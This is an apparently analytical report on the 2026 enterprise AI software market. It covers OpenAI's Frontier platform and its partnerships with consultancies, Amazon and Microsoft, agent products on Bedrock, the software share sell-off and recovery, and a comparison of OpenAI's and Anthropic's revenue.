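Sceptics of the sell-off doubted that large companies would change systems so quickly. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush said these companies cannot move their established processes to new AI tools overnight. A company that replaces its CRM system has to transfer years of records, rebuild the connections to other programs and retrain its staff. It also needs a record, for auditors, of who approved a refund or changed a salary, and business software already keeps such logs. According to Nolan, Gartner analysts called Cowork and its plugins "potential disrupters for task-level knowledge work" but not a replacement for the applications that run critical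 operations.

The same distinction applies within Thomson Reuters, which earns about half its revenue from legal professionals. In *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, Morningstar judged that Anthropic threatened the company's tools for automating legal work more than its database. A plugin can review a contract but does not include Westlaw's archive of cases.

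Security, audits and switching costs are strong reasons to keep the software but weaker reasons to keep every seat. The furniture retailer can keep its CRM system, with all its records and logs, and still cancel 300 accounts.

### The recovery in share prices

The index kept falling until April, when it was more than 26% below its level in late January. The losses extended beyond the largest companies. 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), a Chinese industry report, found that, with each company weighted equally, the shares of 153 business software companies had fallen 23.8% by 10 April.

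Prices began to recover in late June. From July to September the index had its best quarter since 2020, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since the previous November, 5% up on the year. Jose attributed the recovery to strong earnings and to partnerships between software companies and AI labs. Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% in March to 20.6%. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) had called the sell-off a "misguided panic" in August.

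The recovery in the index is weaker evidence about per-seat software than it appears. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had more than doubled during the year. These companies can gain from the spread of agents that threatens CRM suppliers, because more agents create more accounts and connections to protect. Jose also named Accenture, a consulting company, among those whose earnings had lifted the sector.

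Application software shares fell again in November. On 17 November Salesforce dropped 5.7% and Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, dropped 5.5%, according to 每日经济新闻's Chinese market report *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%* (2026). Fear of AI was only one possible reason. The S&P 500 fell for five sessions in a row that month, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026).

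### What Salesforce and ServiceNow reported

ServiceNow's revenue grew 22% in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter of the sell-off, according to *2026软件行业K 型分化* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The analysis argued that companies with deep knowledge of a customer's processes and data were pulling away from those that charged per user for simple features.

Salesforce is a harder test because seats are central to its business. On 2 December it reported revenue of $11.63 billion for the quarter to the end of October, 13% more than a year earlier. But $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data management company acquired since then, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew by between 8% and 9%. A business that customers were abandoning would not grow that fast, but the rate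 is modest for a company that says demand for its AI is accelerating.

Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told analysts that customers' seats were "durable" and that the company had lengthened its contracts. The revenue figures could reflect durable seats or fewer seats at higher prices. Longer contracts protect Salesforce's income and delay when customers can cut seats. Salesforce forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares were down about 11% early on 3 December. ServiceNow was down 5.5%, while several cybersecurity companies rose by more than 10%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge at the open while Salesforce drops 11%* (2026).

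Salesforce's results only partly show whether charging for agents can replace charging for seats. The company had published revenue for Agentforce, its agent platform, in each of the previous four quarters, but left the figure out in December, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). Instead, it reported that its AI agents and features had completed 7.2 billion tasks. *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (EconoTimes, 2026) compared that with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period.

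The task count shows that use is growing, but it doesn't measure income. At 90 cents each, the price in the invented example, 7.2 billion tasks would have brought in about $6.5 billion, more than half of Salesforce's revenue for the quarter. Its tasks must be much smaller or cheaper than those in the example. Salesforce earlier reported annualised revenue of about $3.9 billion from Agentforce and Data 360, its customer data product. That $3.9 billion is about 8% of the revenue Salesforce expects for the year, and part of it comes from data services rather than agents.

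With its December results, Salesforce also introduced ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets salespeople look up and update their Salesforce records through ChatGPT. It had already built similar links to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Salesforce keeps the records and the permissions, as it had argued it should, but salespeople spend more of the day in OpenAI's product, as investors had feared. The plugin also fits Simo's promise to work with established suppliers, although she had talked about OpenAI bringing customers to suppliers' agents, and here Salesforce brings its data to OpenAI's users.

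Salesforce has also spent heavily on its own automation. It bought Fin, which automates customer service, for $3.6 billion, and in November agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which does similar work. Handling complaints and enquiries is among the tasks that outside agents could most easily take over.

The prediction that agents would rapidly replace business software had failed by December 2026. Rebecca Wettemann, who heads the research firm Valoir, told Jose that the change "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. It is still unclear whether agents will reduce the number of seats companies buy or the price of each. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management said the real test would come in the second half of 2027, when additional data centres could increase the threat to software vendors from companies writing their own software with AI.

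## How Frontier was sold and what followed it, February to December 2026

Frontier needed engineers to install it and salespeople whom large companies already trusted. When it launched, analysts doubted that OpenAI had enough of either. On 23 February 2026, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with four consulting firms under the name Frontier Alliances.

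### Four consulting firms

McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) advise a customer's executives on where to start with agents, how to reorganise work around them and how to persuade staff to use them. Accenture and Capgemini give similar advice, but also connect Frontier to the customer's systems and data. For the furniture retailer in the earlier example, BCG might recommend which complaints agents should handle and what the customer service staff should do instead. Capgemini might then link the payment and CRM systems. Each firm agreed to build an OpenAI-certified team, and OpenAI promised technical help, access to its researchers and early information about its plans.

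Denise Dresser told CNBC that OpenAI had turned to consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the companies it wanted to reach, TechInformed reported. This partly answered Mark Beccue's objection that customers' trust takes years to build, since OpenAI could now rely on trust the consultancies had earned. But the consultancies were not committed to OpenAI alone. Accenture was giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff and was also one of Anthropic's large customers.

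According to Fortune (2026), the partnerships made Frontier a more concrete threat to traditional business software. Fortune also expected tension between the consultancies and the software companies. Consulting firms earn fees from installing products such as Salesforce's, so recommending Frontier may mean recommending against a product they also work with.

### Amazon's $50 billion agreement

On 27 February OpenAI announced a much larger partnership with Amazon, whose cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computing power and software. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership* that Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion, 70% of the total, would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", but OpenAI did not name the conditions.

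OpenAI also agreed to buy more computing from AWS, adding $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement. The added spending averages $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's full investment would cover four years of it. OpenAI committed to using about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips. By Sarah Friar's figures, that was about as much computing capacity as OpenAI had in total in 2025.

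The important term for Frontier made AWS its "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider". OpenAI could still sell the platform itself, but Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to offer it. AWS customers could then get Frontier from a supplier they already used. The arrangement was awkward for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, because it gave Microsoft's main cloud competitor a right to sell Frontier that Microsoft lacked.

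Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement on the same day to explain how the Amazon deal fitted their agreement. They said that OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier", would stay on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2026). A customer could therefore buy Frontier through Amazon while Microsoft's machines ran it. But OpenAI had also written that Amazon's Trainium chips would help meet demand for Frontier. Both statements can be true if different parts of the platform run in different places, but the companies did not describe such a division.

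### One refund through a stateless API and a stateful runtime

OpenAI and Amazon also agreed to build a Stateful Runtime Environment, which customers would use through Bedrock, the AWS service that gives companies access to AI models. A stateful runtime keeps a record of what has happened so far in a task, which a stateless API doesn't keep between requests.

The furniture retailer's $640 refund takes six steps, from finding the order to updating the customer's record, and a supervisor must approve it before the agent can pay. The supervisor may have gone home when the request arrives.

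With a stateless API, the retailer's own program manages the case. It sends the model the complaint, the refund policy and a list of available tools, and the model returns a call for the order record. The program fetches the record, adds it to the earlier material and sends everything again. It repeats this process after each later step. If the first request contains 5,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000, the sixth request contains 15,000 tokens, and the six requests together contain 60,000.

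When the model proposes the refund, the program has to save the case overnight, match the supervisor's approval to it in the morning and continue from the right place. If the program crashes after issuing the refund but before recording it, it must detect on restarting that the refund was already issued, or the customer will get $640 twice. The retailer's developers have to write, test and maintain the code for all of this.

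A stateful runtime stores the conversation, each tool's results, the stage the task has reached and the agent's permissions. An agent handling a refund can therefore wait for a supervisor and then resume at that step. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) listed finance processes with approvals and customer support across several systems as suitable uses.

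The saving is mostly in developers' time. The runtime must still supply the model with the relevant text at each step, because the model does not remember the case. Discounts for repeated text also bring the cost of a stateless system below the full price of 60,000 tokens. Amazon (2026) later offered 90% off repeated input for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In the example, 45,000 of the 60,000 tokens are repeats, so with that discount the retailer would pay about the full price of 19,500 tokens.

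### Why the difference mattered to Microsoft

Under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, Azure was the only cloud that could host stateless APIs for OpenAI's models. The joint statement applied this even to stateless requests that resulted from the partnership with Amazon. AWS could therefore plan to sell a stateful runtime for long-running agents, but it could not process a single, self-contained request to GPT on its own servers.

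The contract's distinction between stateless and stateful services was harder to apply in practice. An agent in a stateful runtime still sends text to a model at every step, and each exchange could count as a stateless request inside a larger stateful service. On that reading, Azure would have had to host the model, which does the most expensive part of the work. The joint statement did not define "stateless" precisely enough to settle the question.

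The question mattered much less after 27 April, two months after the Amazon announcement, when Microsoft (2026) published new terms that let OpenAI serve all its products through any cloud. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, would no longer pay OpenAI a share of revenue from reselling its products.

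| Term | In February | From 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless APIs for OpenAI's models | On Azure only | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's own products | Frontier and others on Azure | Normally on Azure first, but allowed on any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Share of revenue from resold products | None |
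| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |

Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research service that follows Microsoft, was only partly right that the new agreement formalized what OpenAI was already doing through its deals with AWS and Google Cloud. OpenAI could already rent computing from those companies and distribute Frontier through Amazon, but it could not offer its standard API on their clouds. The new terms did not mention Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier, so Google could not necessarily sell the platform, even though OpenAI was now free to use any cloud.

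### OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud

Amazon began offering OpenAI's models the next day, 28 April. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) linked the launch to the change in Microsoft's rights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) listed its three parts: the models, Codex, and a service for building other agents. Frontier, which Amazon had the exclusive right to distribute, was not included.

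Many large companies promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud supplier in return for better terms. *OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents come to AWS* (OpenAI, 2026) states that eligible customers could count spending on Codex towards such a commitment to AWS. If the furniture retailer has promised AWS $10 million a year but needs only $9 million of computing, it can spend the remaining $1 million on Codex without asking for a new budget. Amazon charged the same as OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 models, so customers would buy them there because of existing contracts and controls.

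OpenAI's models and Codex became generally available on Bedrock in June. Customers would pay per token, with no seat licences or per-developer commitments, according to AWS's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026). Autodesk, which makes design software for architects and engineers, said its teams were evaluating the service. On 8 September Amazon added GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

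The agent service, Bedrock Managed Agents, took longer. It does what OpenAI and Amazon said in February that the stateful runtime would do, and seems to be the product of that plan, although OpenAI's April announcement dropped the older name. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes it as a combination of OpenAI's models, the Codex harness and AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. The harness manages the agent's steps, tools and memory. AgentCore supplies the computers that run the agents, and offers further tools to monitor and evaluate them.

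In Managed Agents, each agent has its own AWS identity and permissions, and both the agent and the model run inside AWS. The furniture retailer could use it to build the whole refund process, including the overnight wait. Frontier offers much the same, but also promises to connect and interpret data from across the company. A retailer with capable developers and its records already on AWS might decide that it did not need Frontier. Amazon therefore had both the right to distribute Frontier and a product of its own that could take customers from it.

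By 1 December Managed Agents had moved from a limited to a public preview, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI and AWS expand partnership at re:Invent* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that in less than six months on Bedrock, its models had grown faster than any other provider's. It gave no totals, and a newcomer can grow quickly because it starts from zero. In November it had begun selling ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software. The new offers in December mainly concerned security. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), described models for finding software flaws and up to $25 million in credits for companies in essential services, but did not mention Frontier.

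### The companies that install agents

OpenAI still needed its own engineers alongside its four consulting partners. On 11 May it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business that places forward-deployed engineers in customers' organisations. OpenAI (2026) said the new company would start with more than $4 billion from a partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. The private equity firm TPG leads the partnership, and OpenAI keeps majority ownership and control of the company.

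The Deployment Company begins a typical job by examining where AI could be most useful to a customer. It then chooses a few processes with the customer's managers, and its engineers build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and tools. To have staff from the first day, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 deployment specialists. Tomoro's clients had included the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, whose founders had come from Palantir. Axios pointed out that Palantir had long placed engineers with its customers in this way.

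Even with $4 billion, the supply of engineers limits how many customers the company can serve. If Tomoro's 150 people work in teams of three, and each team spends three months with a customer, they can complete 200 jobs a year. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so serving each one once would take more than ten years. This limit helps explain the purchase of Northslope and OpenAI's continued reliance on consultancies.

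The investors can also bring customers. A private equity firm that owns part of the Deployment Company may also own a manufacturer or a chain of clinics that could hire it. Sales to such businesses are weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies with no connection to the investors. The consultancies McKinsey and Capgemini, which joined the Frontier Alliances in February, also invested in the Deployment Company, so they have a financial interest in its success when they advise clients on which AI supplier to choose.

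Anthropic made a similar move at about the same time. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* noted that OpenAI was following an arrangement Anthropic had already made with private equity firms. Axios reported in July that Anthropic was building a services company to help mid-sized businesses use Claude. These businesses are less likely to have engineers who can connect an agent to their systems, and they may find a consultancy like McKinsey too expensive.

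In December OpenAI brought Amazon into this work too. Engineers from AWS, OpenAI and the Deployment Company would work together inside customers' AWS systems. OpenAI and Amazon described this as the first joint team of its kind from a cloud provider and an AI lab. One practical benefit for customers is that when an agent fails, people who know the model and people who know the cloud can work on the problem together.

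### A platform below and an app above

On 8 April, after her first 90 days at OpenAI, Dresser explained how the company meant its business products to fit together. Frontier would be the layer "governing all of a company's agents". Employees would mostly see a single "superapp" that combined ChatGPT, Codex and an agent able to use websites. The furniture retailer would set an agent's access and refund limits in Frontier, and a customer service manager would give the agent work through the app.

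Dresser used OpenAI's own sales team to illustrate the employee's side. The team's agent researches people who have enquired about OpenAI's products, scores them against set criteria, emails the promising ones and updates the CRM system. She named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as companies using Frontier to build and manage agents. But she described the combined app as something OpenAI was "building towards", so her plan does not prove that OpenAI's later products ran on Frontier.

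**Workspace agents** belong to the employee's side of this plan. A company publishes them in ChatGPT, and developers can also start them from other software, according to the menu in OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation. The retailer might publish an agent that summarizes the week's complaints and have its ticketing system start it every Monday. AlgeriaTech's *Why OpenAI is reframing its enterprise pitch* described Frontier as underlying OpenAI's agent products of that spring. But its wording is very close to Dresser's, so it may reflect her plan rather than separate knowledge of how the software works.

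OpenAI released **ChatGPT Work** on 9 July (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows*, SiliconANGLE). ChatGPT Work is more like the superapp than Frontier, since people give it work directly, and it competes with Anthropic's Cowork for the same office tasks. Since September, customers have been able to run it with GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's Bedrock, so a company can keep the app its employees know while Amazon runs the model.

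The software behind ChatGPT Work seems to have come from Codex. OpenAI made that software available to other developers on 10 September, when it released the Agents API. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) said the company had learned how to run long tasks by scaling Codex and "ChatGPT for Work" to millions of people. A developer specifies a task, a model, a set of tools and a place for the agent to run in one API request, and OpenAI then manages the agent, which can work for days. Like Claude, the service can compact a long conversation and divide a job among sub-agents.

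The Agents API covers the same ground as Frontier's agent execution layer, but OpenAI sells it very differently. It opened the beta to all developers, who pay only for tokens and tool use. 鲍's *OpenAI推出Agents API公测版，将Codex底层基础设施向开发者开放* also passes on results from customers. SafetyKit cut the cost of reviewing a case by 60%, and Hypha cut failed agent responses by 86%. Nash, a logistics technology company, said it used thousands of agents to manage deliveries.

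OpenAI had reason to choose these early customers, and the percentages lack starting points. The same percentage drop could take Hypha's agents from 50 failures per 1,000 responses to seven, or from 500 to 70. Readers can at least ask SafetyKit or Hypha about their results, which they could not do with the anonymous companies in the Frontier announcement.

### Presence and Dots

On 22 July, OpenAI introduced Presence, an AI agent product that works by voice or chat on jobs such as resolving billing problems, helping with insurance claims and answering employees' IT questions. According to *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (OpenAI, 2026), it starts with one job, and the agent gets only the information and access needed for that job. The business using it decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

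The furniture retailer could use Presence to answer calls about duplicate charges. Before raising its refund limit from $500 to $700, it could run simulated calls to see whether the agent followed the new rule. After the change, Codex would examine real calls and cases the agent had passed to people, then suggest improvements. An employee would test and approve each suggestion before the agent used it.

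OpenAI reported that Presence resolves 75% of incoming problems on the company's own English-language support line without human help, and that the improvement process cut the share of calls passed to people by 15 percentage points in ten days. If the 75% was measured after that improvement, the share passed to people fell from 40% to 25%. That would be a large gain, but OpenAI did not explain how it decides that a problem is resolved, and the 75% could include callers who hung up in frustration.

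There was less evidence from outside OpenAI. OpenAI called Presence "battle-tested", but said that the bank BBVA was "exploring" voice support in Mexico and that the Japanese company SoftBank was "testing" customer conversations. The company IAG was exploring its use during surges in demand, such as severe weather. BBVA and SoftBank were also founding partners in the Deployment Company, which makes them less independent as references. OpenAI offered Presence to eligible companies in what it called limited general availability, and its engineers or selected integrators led every installation.

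OpenAI did not mention the Frontier platform when it introduced Presence, so it is unclear whether one runs on the other. Both cover permissions, connections to company systems and testing. Frontier is meant to hold the rules and information for all of a company's agents, while Presence can begin with a single phone line. Presence could replace Frontier for a company that mainly wants to automate customer service, but a company that wants many kinds of agents would still need a way to manage them together.

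Dots, which OpenAI launched in September, are less closely connected to Frontier. They are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. The user decides what a Dot can access, whereas in Frontier the employer sets an agent's permissions. Dots are therefore mainly a consumer product, although an employee could use one for work by connecting a work email account.

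### Whether Frontier became an ordinary product

In February OpenAI twice promised to make Frontier more widely available over the next few months. In November 2026 it still had a product page for Frontier, which it described as the platform "powering enterprise AI". OpenAI listed no price there and did not say that Frontier had become generally available. It offered an Enterprise Frontier Program, in which engineers from the Deployment Company work with the customer's team. There was no public sign that a company could buy Frontier as simply as it could buy ChatGPT Enterprise or use the Agents API.

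One explanation is that Frontier's most distinctive part is also the hardest to standardise. A developer can start an agent through the Agents API without help, because every customer can use the same execution environment. But somebody still has to find out why the retailer's payment and CRM systems give the same person different numbers. Ashley and colleagues asked in February how OpenAI would turn such work into a product that scales. By the end of the year OpenAI had raised billions of dollars and bought two firms to expand its capacity for this work, but it had not shown that it could reduce the amount Frontier required.

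HP is the clearest public example of a launch customer expanding its use of Frontier. On 30 June, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* that HP was expanding the platform in customer service, software development, employees' work and internal operations. HP would probably not have done this if its first trials had gone badly. But the expansion does not show how much time or money HP saved, and HP may have expanded the platform because it expected benefits later.

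OpenAI's examples on the product page are no easier to assess than the ones it published at launch. They identify customers by industry, not by name. In one, a manufacturer simulates where to place its factories and capacity to "optimize $1B+ in CapEx", or spending on buildings and equipment. The billion dollars is what the company plans to spend, not what it saved. A 2% reduction would save $20 million, but OpenAI does not give the actual percentage.

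### Anthropic's agents on the same cloud

After releasing Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic needed to give employers more control over agents that ran longer or handled sensitive data. On 2 December 2026, Amazon released a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which combines Anthropic's agent harness with AWS's security and controls. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) described it as a service that AWS operates, so customers do not have to build and run the surrounding system.

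The design is close to that of OpenAI's Managed Agents. Each product runs the model maker's harness under Amazon's controls. Both were still in preview in December. The furniture retailer could try its refund process with each, using much of the same AWS setup, and compare how often the agents made mistakes. It would still have to adjust its instructions and tests, since the two harnesses manage an agent's steps differently.

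Amazon also began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres through AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the building and electricity, and Amazon installs and runs the chips and software. Claude processes requests on those machines, and Amazon says Anthropic has no access to the customer's content. This is useful to banks and public bodies that cannot legally send certain data elsewhere. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras were among the organisations considering it. OpenAI had not promised at Frontier's launch to keep model requests on a customer's own machines.

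When Frontier launched, critics feared lock-in. By December, AWS offered managed agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company could keep its data and access controls with Amazon and change the model when a better one came out. It would then depend less on either AI lab but more on Amazon.

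## Revenue and customers of the two companies through 2026

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue between April and June 2026, the first full quarter after OpenAI launched Frontier. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half the next quarter, to $10 billion, mostly because it sold more to businesses. Anthropic's revenue was still higher, at $17 billion.

### Three quarters of revenue and losses

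| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI's operating loss, including stock pay | $9.3 billion | $12.3 billion | – |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss | – | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Anthropic's operating result | – | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

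Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because it published them in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a company is legally liable for false statements. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and reports its results to investors privately. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI shared its third-quarter revenue on an investor call on 10 November. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, confirmed the $10 billion figure in an interview that day.

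Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November to add third-quarter results, including revenue of $16.96 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the filing that revenue rose about 144% from the first quarter to the second and about 47% from the second to the third. Those growth rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and about $11.5 billion in the second.

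Two published totals confirm these figures. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) gave $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, and *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (AP, 2026) gave $33.2 billion for the first nine months. A second quarter of about $11.55 billion fits both totals and both growth rates, which may be why some reports print $11.5 billion and others $11.6 billion. The first-quarter figure also matches the $4.73 billion in a Chinese report from August, 赵's *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*.

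OpenAI's revenue was $1 billion higher than Anthropic's in the first quarter of 2026 but nearly $5 billion lower in the second. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. If both companies' sales rose smoothly, Anthropic's monthly revenue would have passed OpenAI's in about March, a month after the Frontier launch. The two grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, but Anthropic's lead widened to about $7 billion because it started from a larger base.

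OpenAI's losses have been reported on two measures that can't be combined into one series. *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026) gives operating losses reported by The Wall Street Journal, which include stock pay for staff. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises adjusted losses from documents the Journal saw later. The adjusted loss for the second quarter is $2.2 billion smaller than the operating loss, probably because it leaves out most or all of the stock pay.

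By the adjusted measure, OpenAI's loss grew by $0.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue grew by $3.3 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter.

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third, when its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. It mainly blamed computing bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. Its expenses also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing still reduced its profitability, and its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

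Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares. That charge has little to do with whether selling Claude makes money, so the operating results are a better comparison with OpenAI. Anthropic's future spending is a more practical concern, because $70 billion of its computing and infrastructure commitments is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

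### Why reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at both $50 billion and $70 billion

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 29 September, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times put it near $50 billion. Axios then published a correction, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), which explained that the higher figure came from an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic counts its own.

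The companies record revenue from sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and the $16 as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which here would be $84. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the choice depends on how each company sees its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

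The $16 in the example is realistic. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of sales made through them, and those sales were half of its revenue in 2025. If the same proportions held in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's method would cut Anthropic's revenue by about $1.4 billion, to $15.6 billion. Anthropic would still be well ahead of OpenAI and would still have passed it in the second quarter.

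The same adjustment cannot raise OpenAI's figure from $50 billion to $70 billion. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, OpenAI would need $125 billion of annual sales through them to add $20 billion. The estimate may have included Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft has paid OpenAI nothing for those sales since April, so including them would make the comparison with Anthropic unfair, because Anthropic receives most of the money from its partners' sales.

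Another possible explanation is a mistake about dates. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cited a report by The Information that the $70 billion figure began as one investor's estimate. The estimate followed Friar's statement that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Press reports had put annualised revenue at $40 billion in August. Raising $40 billion by 70% gives $68 billion, but the 70% growth was from the lower June figure. The August figure was also too high, because it included Azure revenue that OpenAI no longer received.

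Reports differ on whether the $70 billion figure came from OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event, while a person familiar with the documents told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. According to The Information, OpenAI did not dispute the earlier reports.

The $70 billion annual rate cannot reflect OpenAI's revenue by its own accounting, because it is inconsistent with the quarterly results. At that rate, OpenAI would have brought in $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August. That is about $2.1 billion a month, less than the monthly average for the second quarter, yet Friar had told shareholders that revenue rose 20% in July.

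The $50 billion figure fits much better. Growth of 70% over three months is about 19% a month. At that rate, monthly revenue in a $10 billion quarter would be roughly $2.8 billion, $3.3 billion and $3.9 billion, and September's revenue would annualise to about $47 billion. OpenAI has since given $70 billion as its forecast for the end of the year. To reach it from $50 billion, annualised revenue would have to grow 40% in three months.

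A similar calculation shows that OpenAI was catching up by September, even though Anthropic's lead for the whole quarter had widened. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in July, or about $5.4 billion a month. To reach $16.96 billion for the quarter, it needed to average about $5.8 billion in August and September, 6% more than in July. OpenAI's estimated average for those two months is about 31% above its July revenue. The estimate for Anthropic is rough, because a company can base an annualised figure on an unusually good few weeks, but most of Anthropic's growth in the quarter seems to have come by the end of July.

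### Business revenue passes consumer revenue

In mid-August Friar told shareholders that OpenAI now earned more from businesses than from consumers. She had forecast an even split for the end of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* quoted her saying that OpenAI "entered the year at 60-40", with consumers ahead.

In November Friar added figures that make it possible to test the claim. 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), a Chinese report of her interview, says that in the third quarter business revenue doubled and consumer revenue rose 20%, leaving each at half of the total. If *b* and *c* are business and consumer revenue in the second quarter, in billions of dollars, then:

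*b* + *c* = 6.7

2*b* + 1.2*c* = 10

Solving gives *b* = 2.45 and *c* = 4.25, which puts third-quarter revenue at about $4.9 billion from businesses and $5.1 billion from consumers. Friar's growth rates, her even split and the reported totals are therefore consistent with one another.

Her August statement is plausible but less certain. Business revenue was growing faster, so if it averaged slightly less than half of the total over the quarter, it probably began below half in July, passed it around August and ended above it in September. Friar's numbers are rounded, so the true date could be a few weeks earlier or later. The $40 billion she gave as OpenAI's annualised revenue at the same meeting may also have included the old Azure revenue. If it did, and she counted that revenue as business income, business revenue would have appeared to pass half earlier than it did.

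OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled in a year, from about $12 billion in the summer of 2025 to $40 billion. The Next Web also described the $40 billion as roughly double the figure of a year earlier, but it was about double the figure from the end of 2025.

By the same equations, OpenAI's business sales appear to have been weak in the spring. If businesses supplied 40% of first-quarter revenue, or about $2.3 billion, the second quarter's $2.45 billion would be a rise of only about 7%, and the business share would have fallen to 37%. The loss of Microsoft's payments in April probably explains part of this weakness, since those payments came from selling OpenAI's models to companies. The doubling in the third quarter would then have started from a reduced base.

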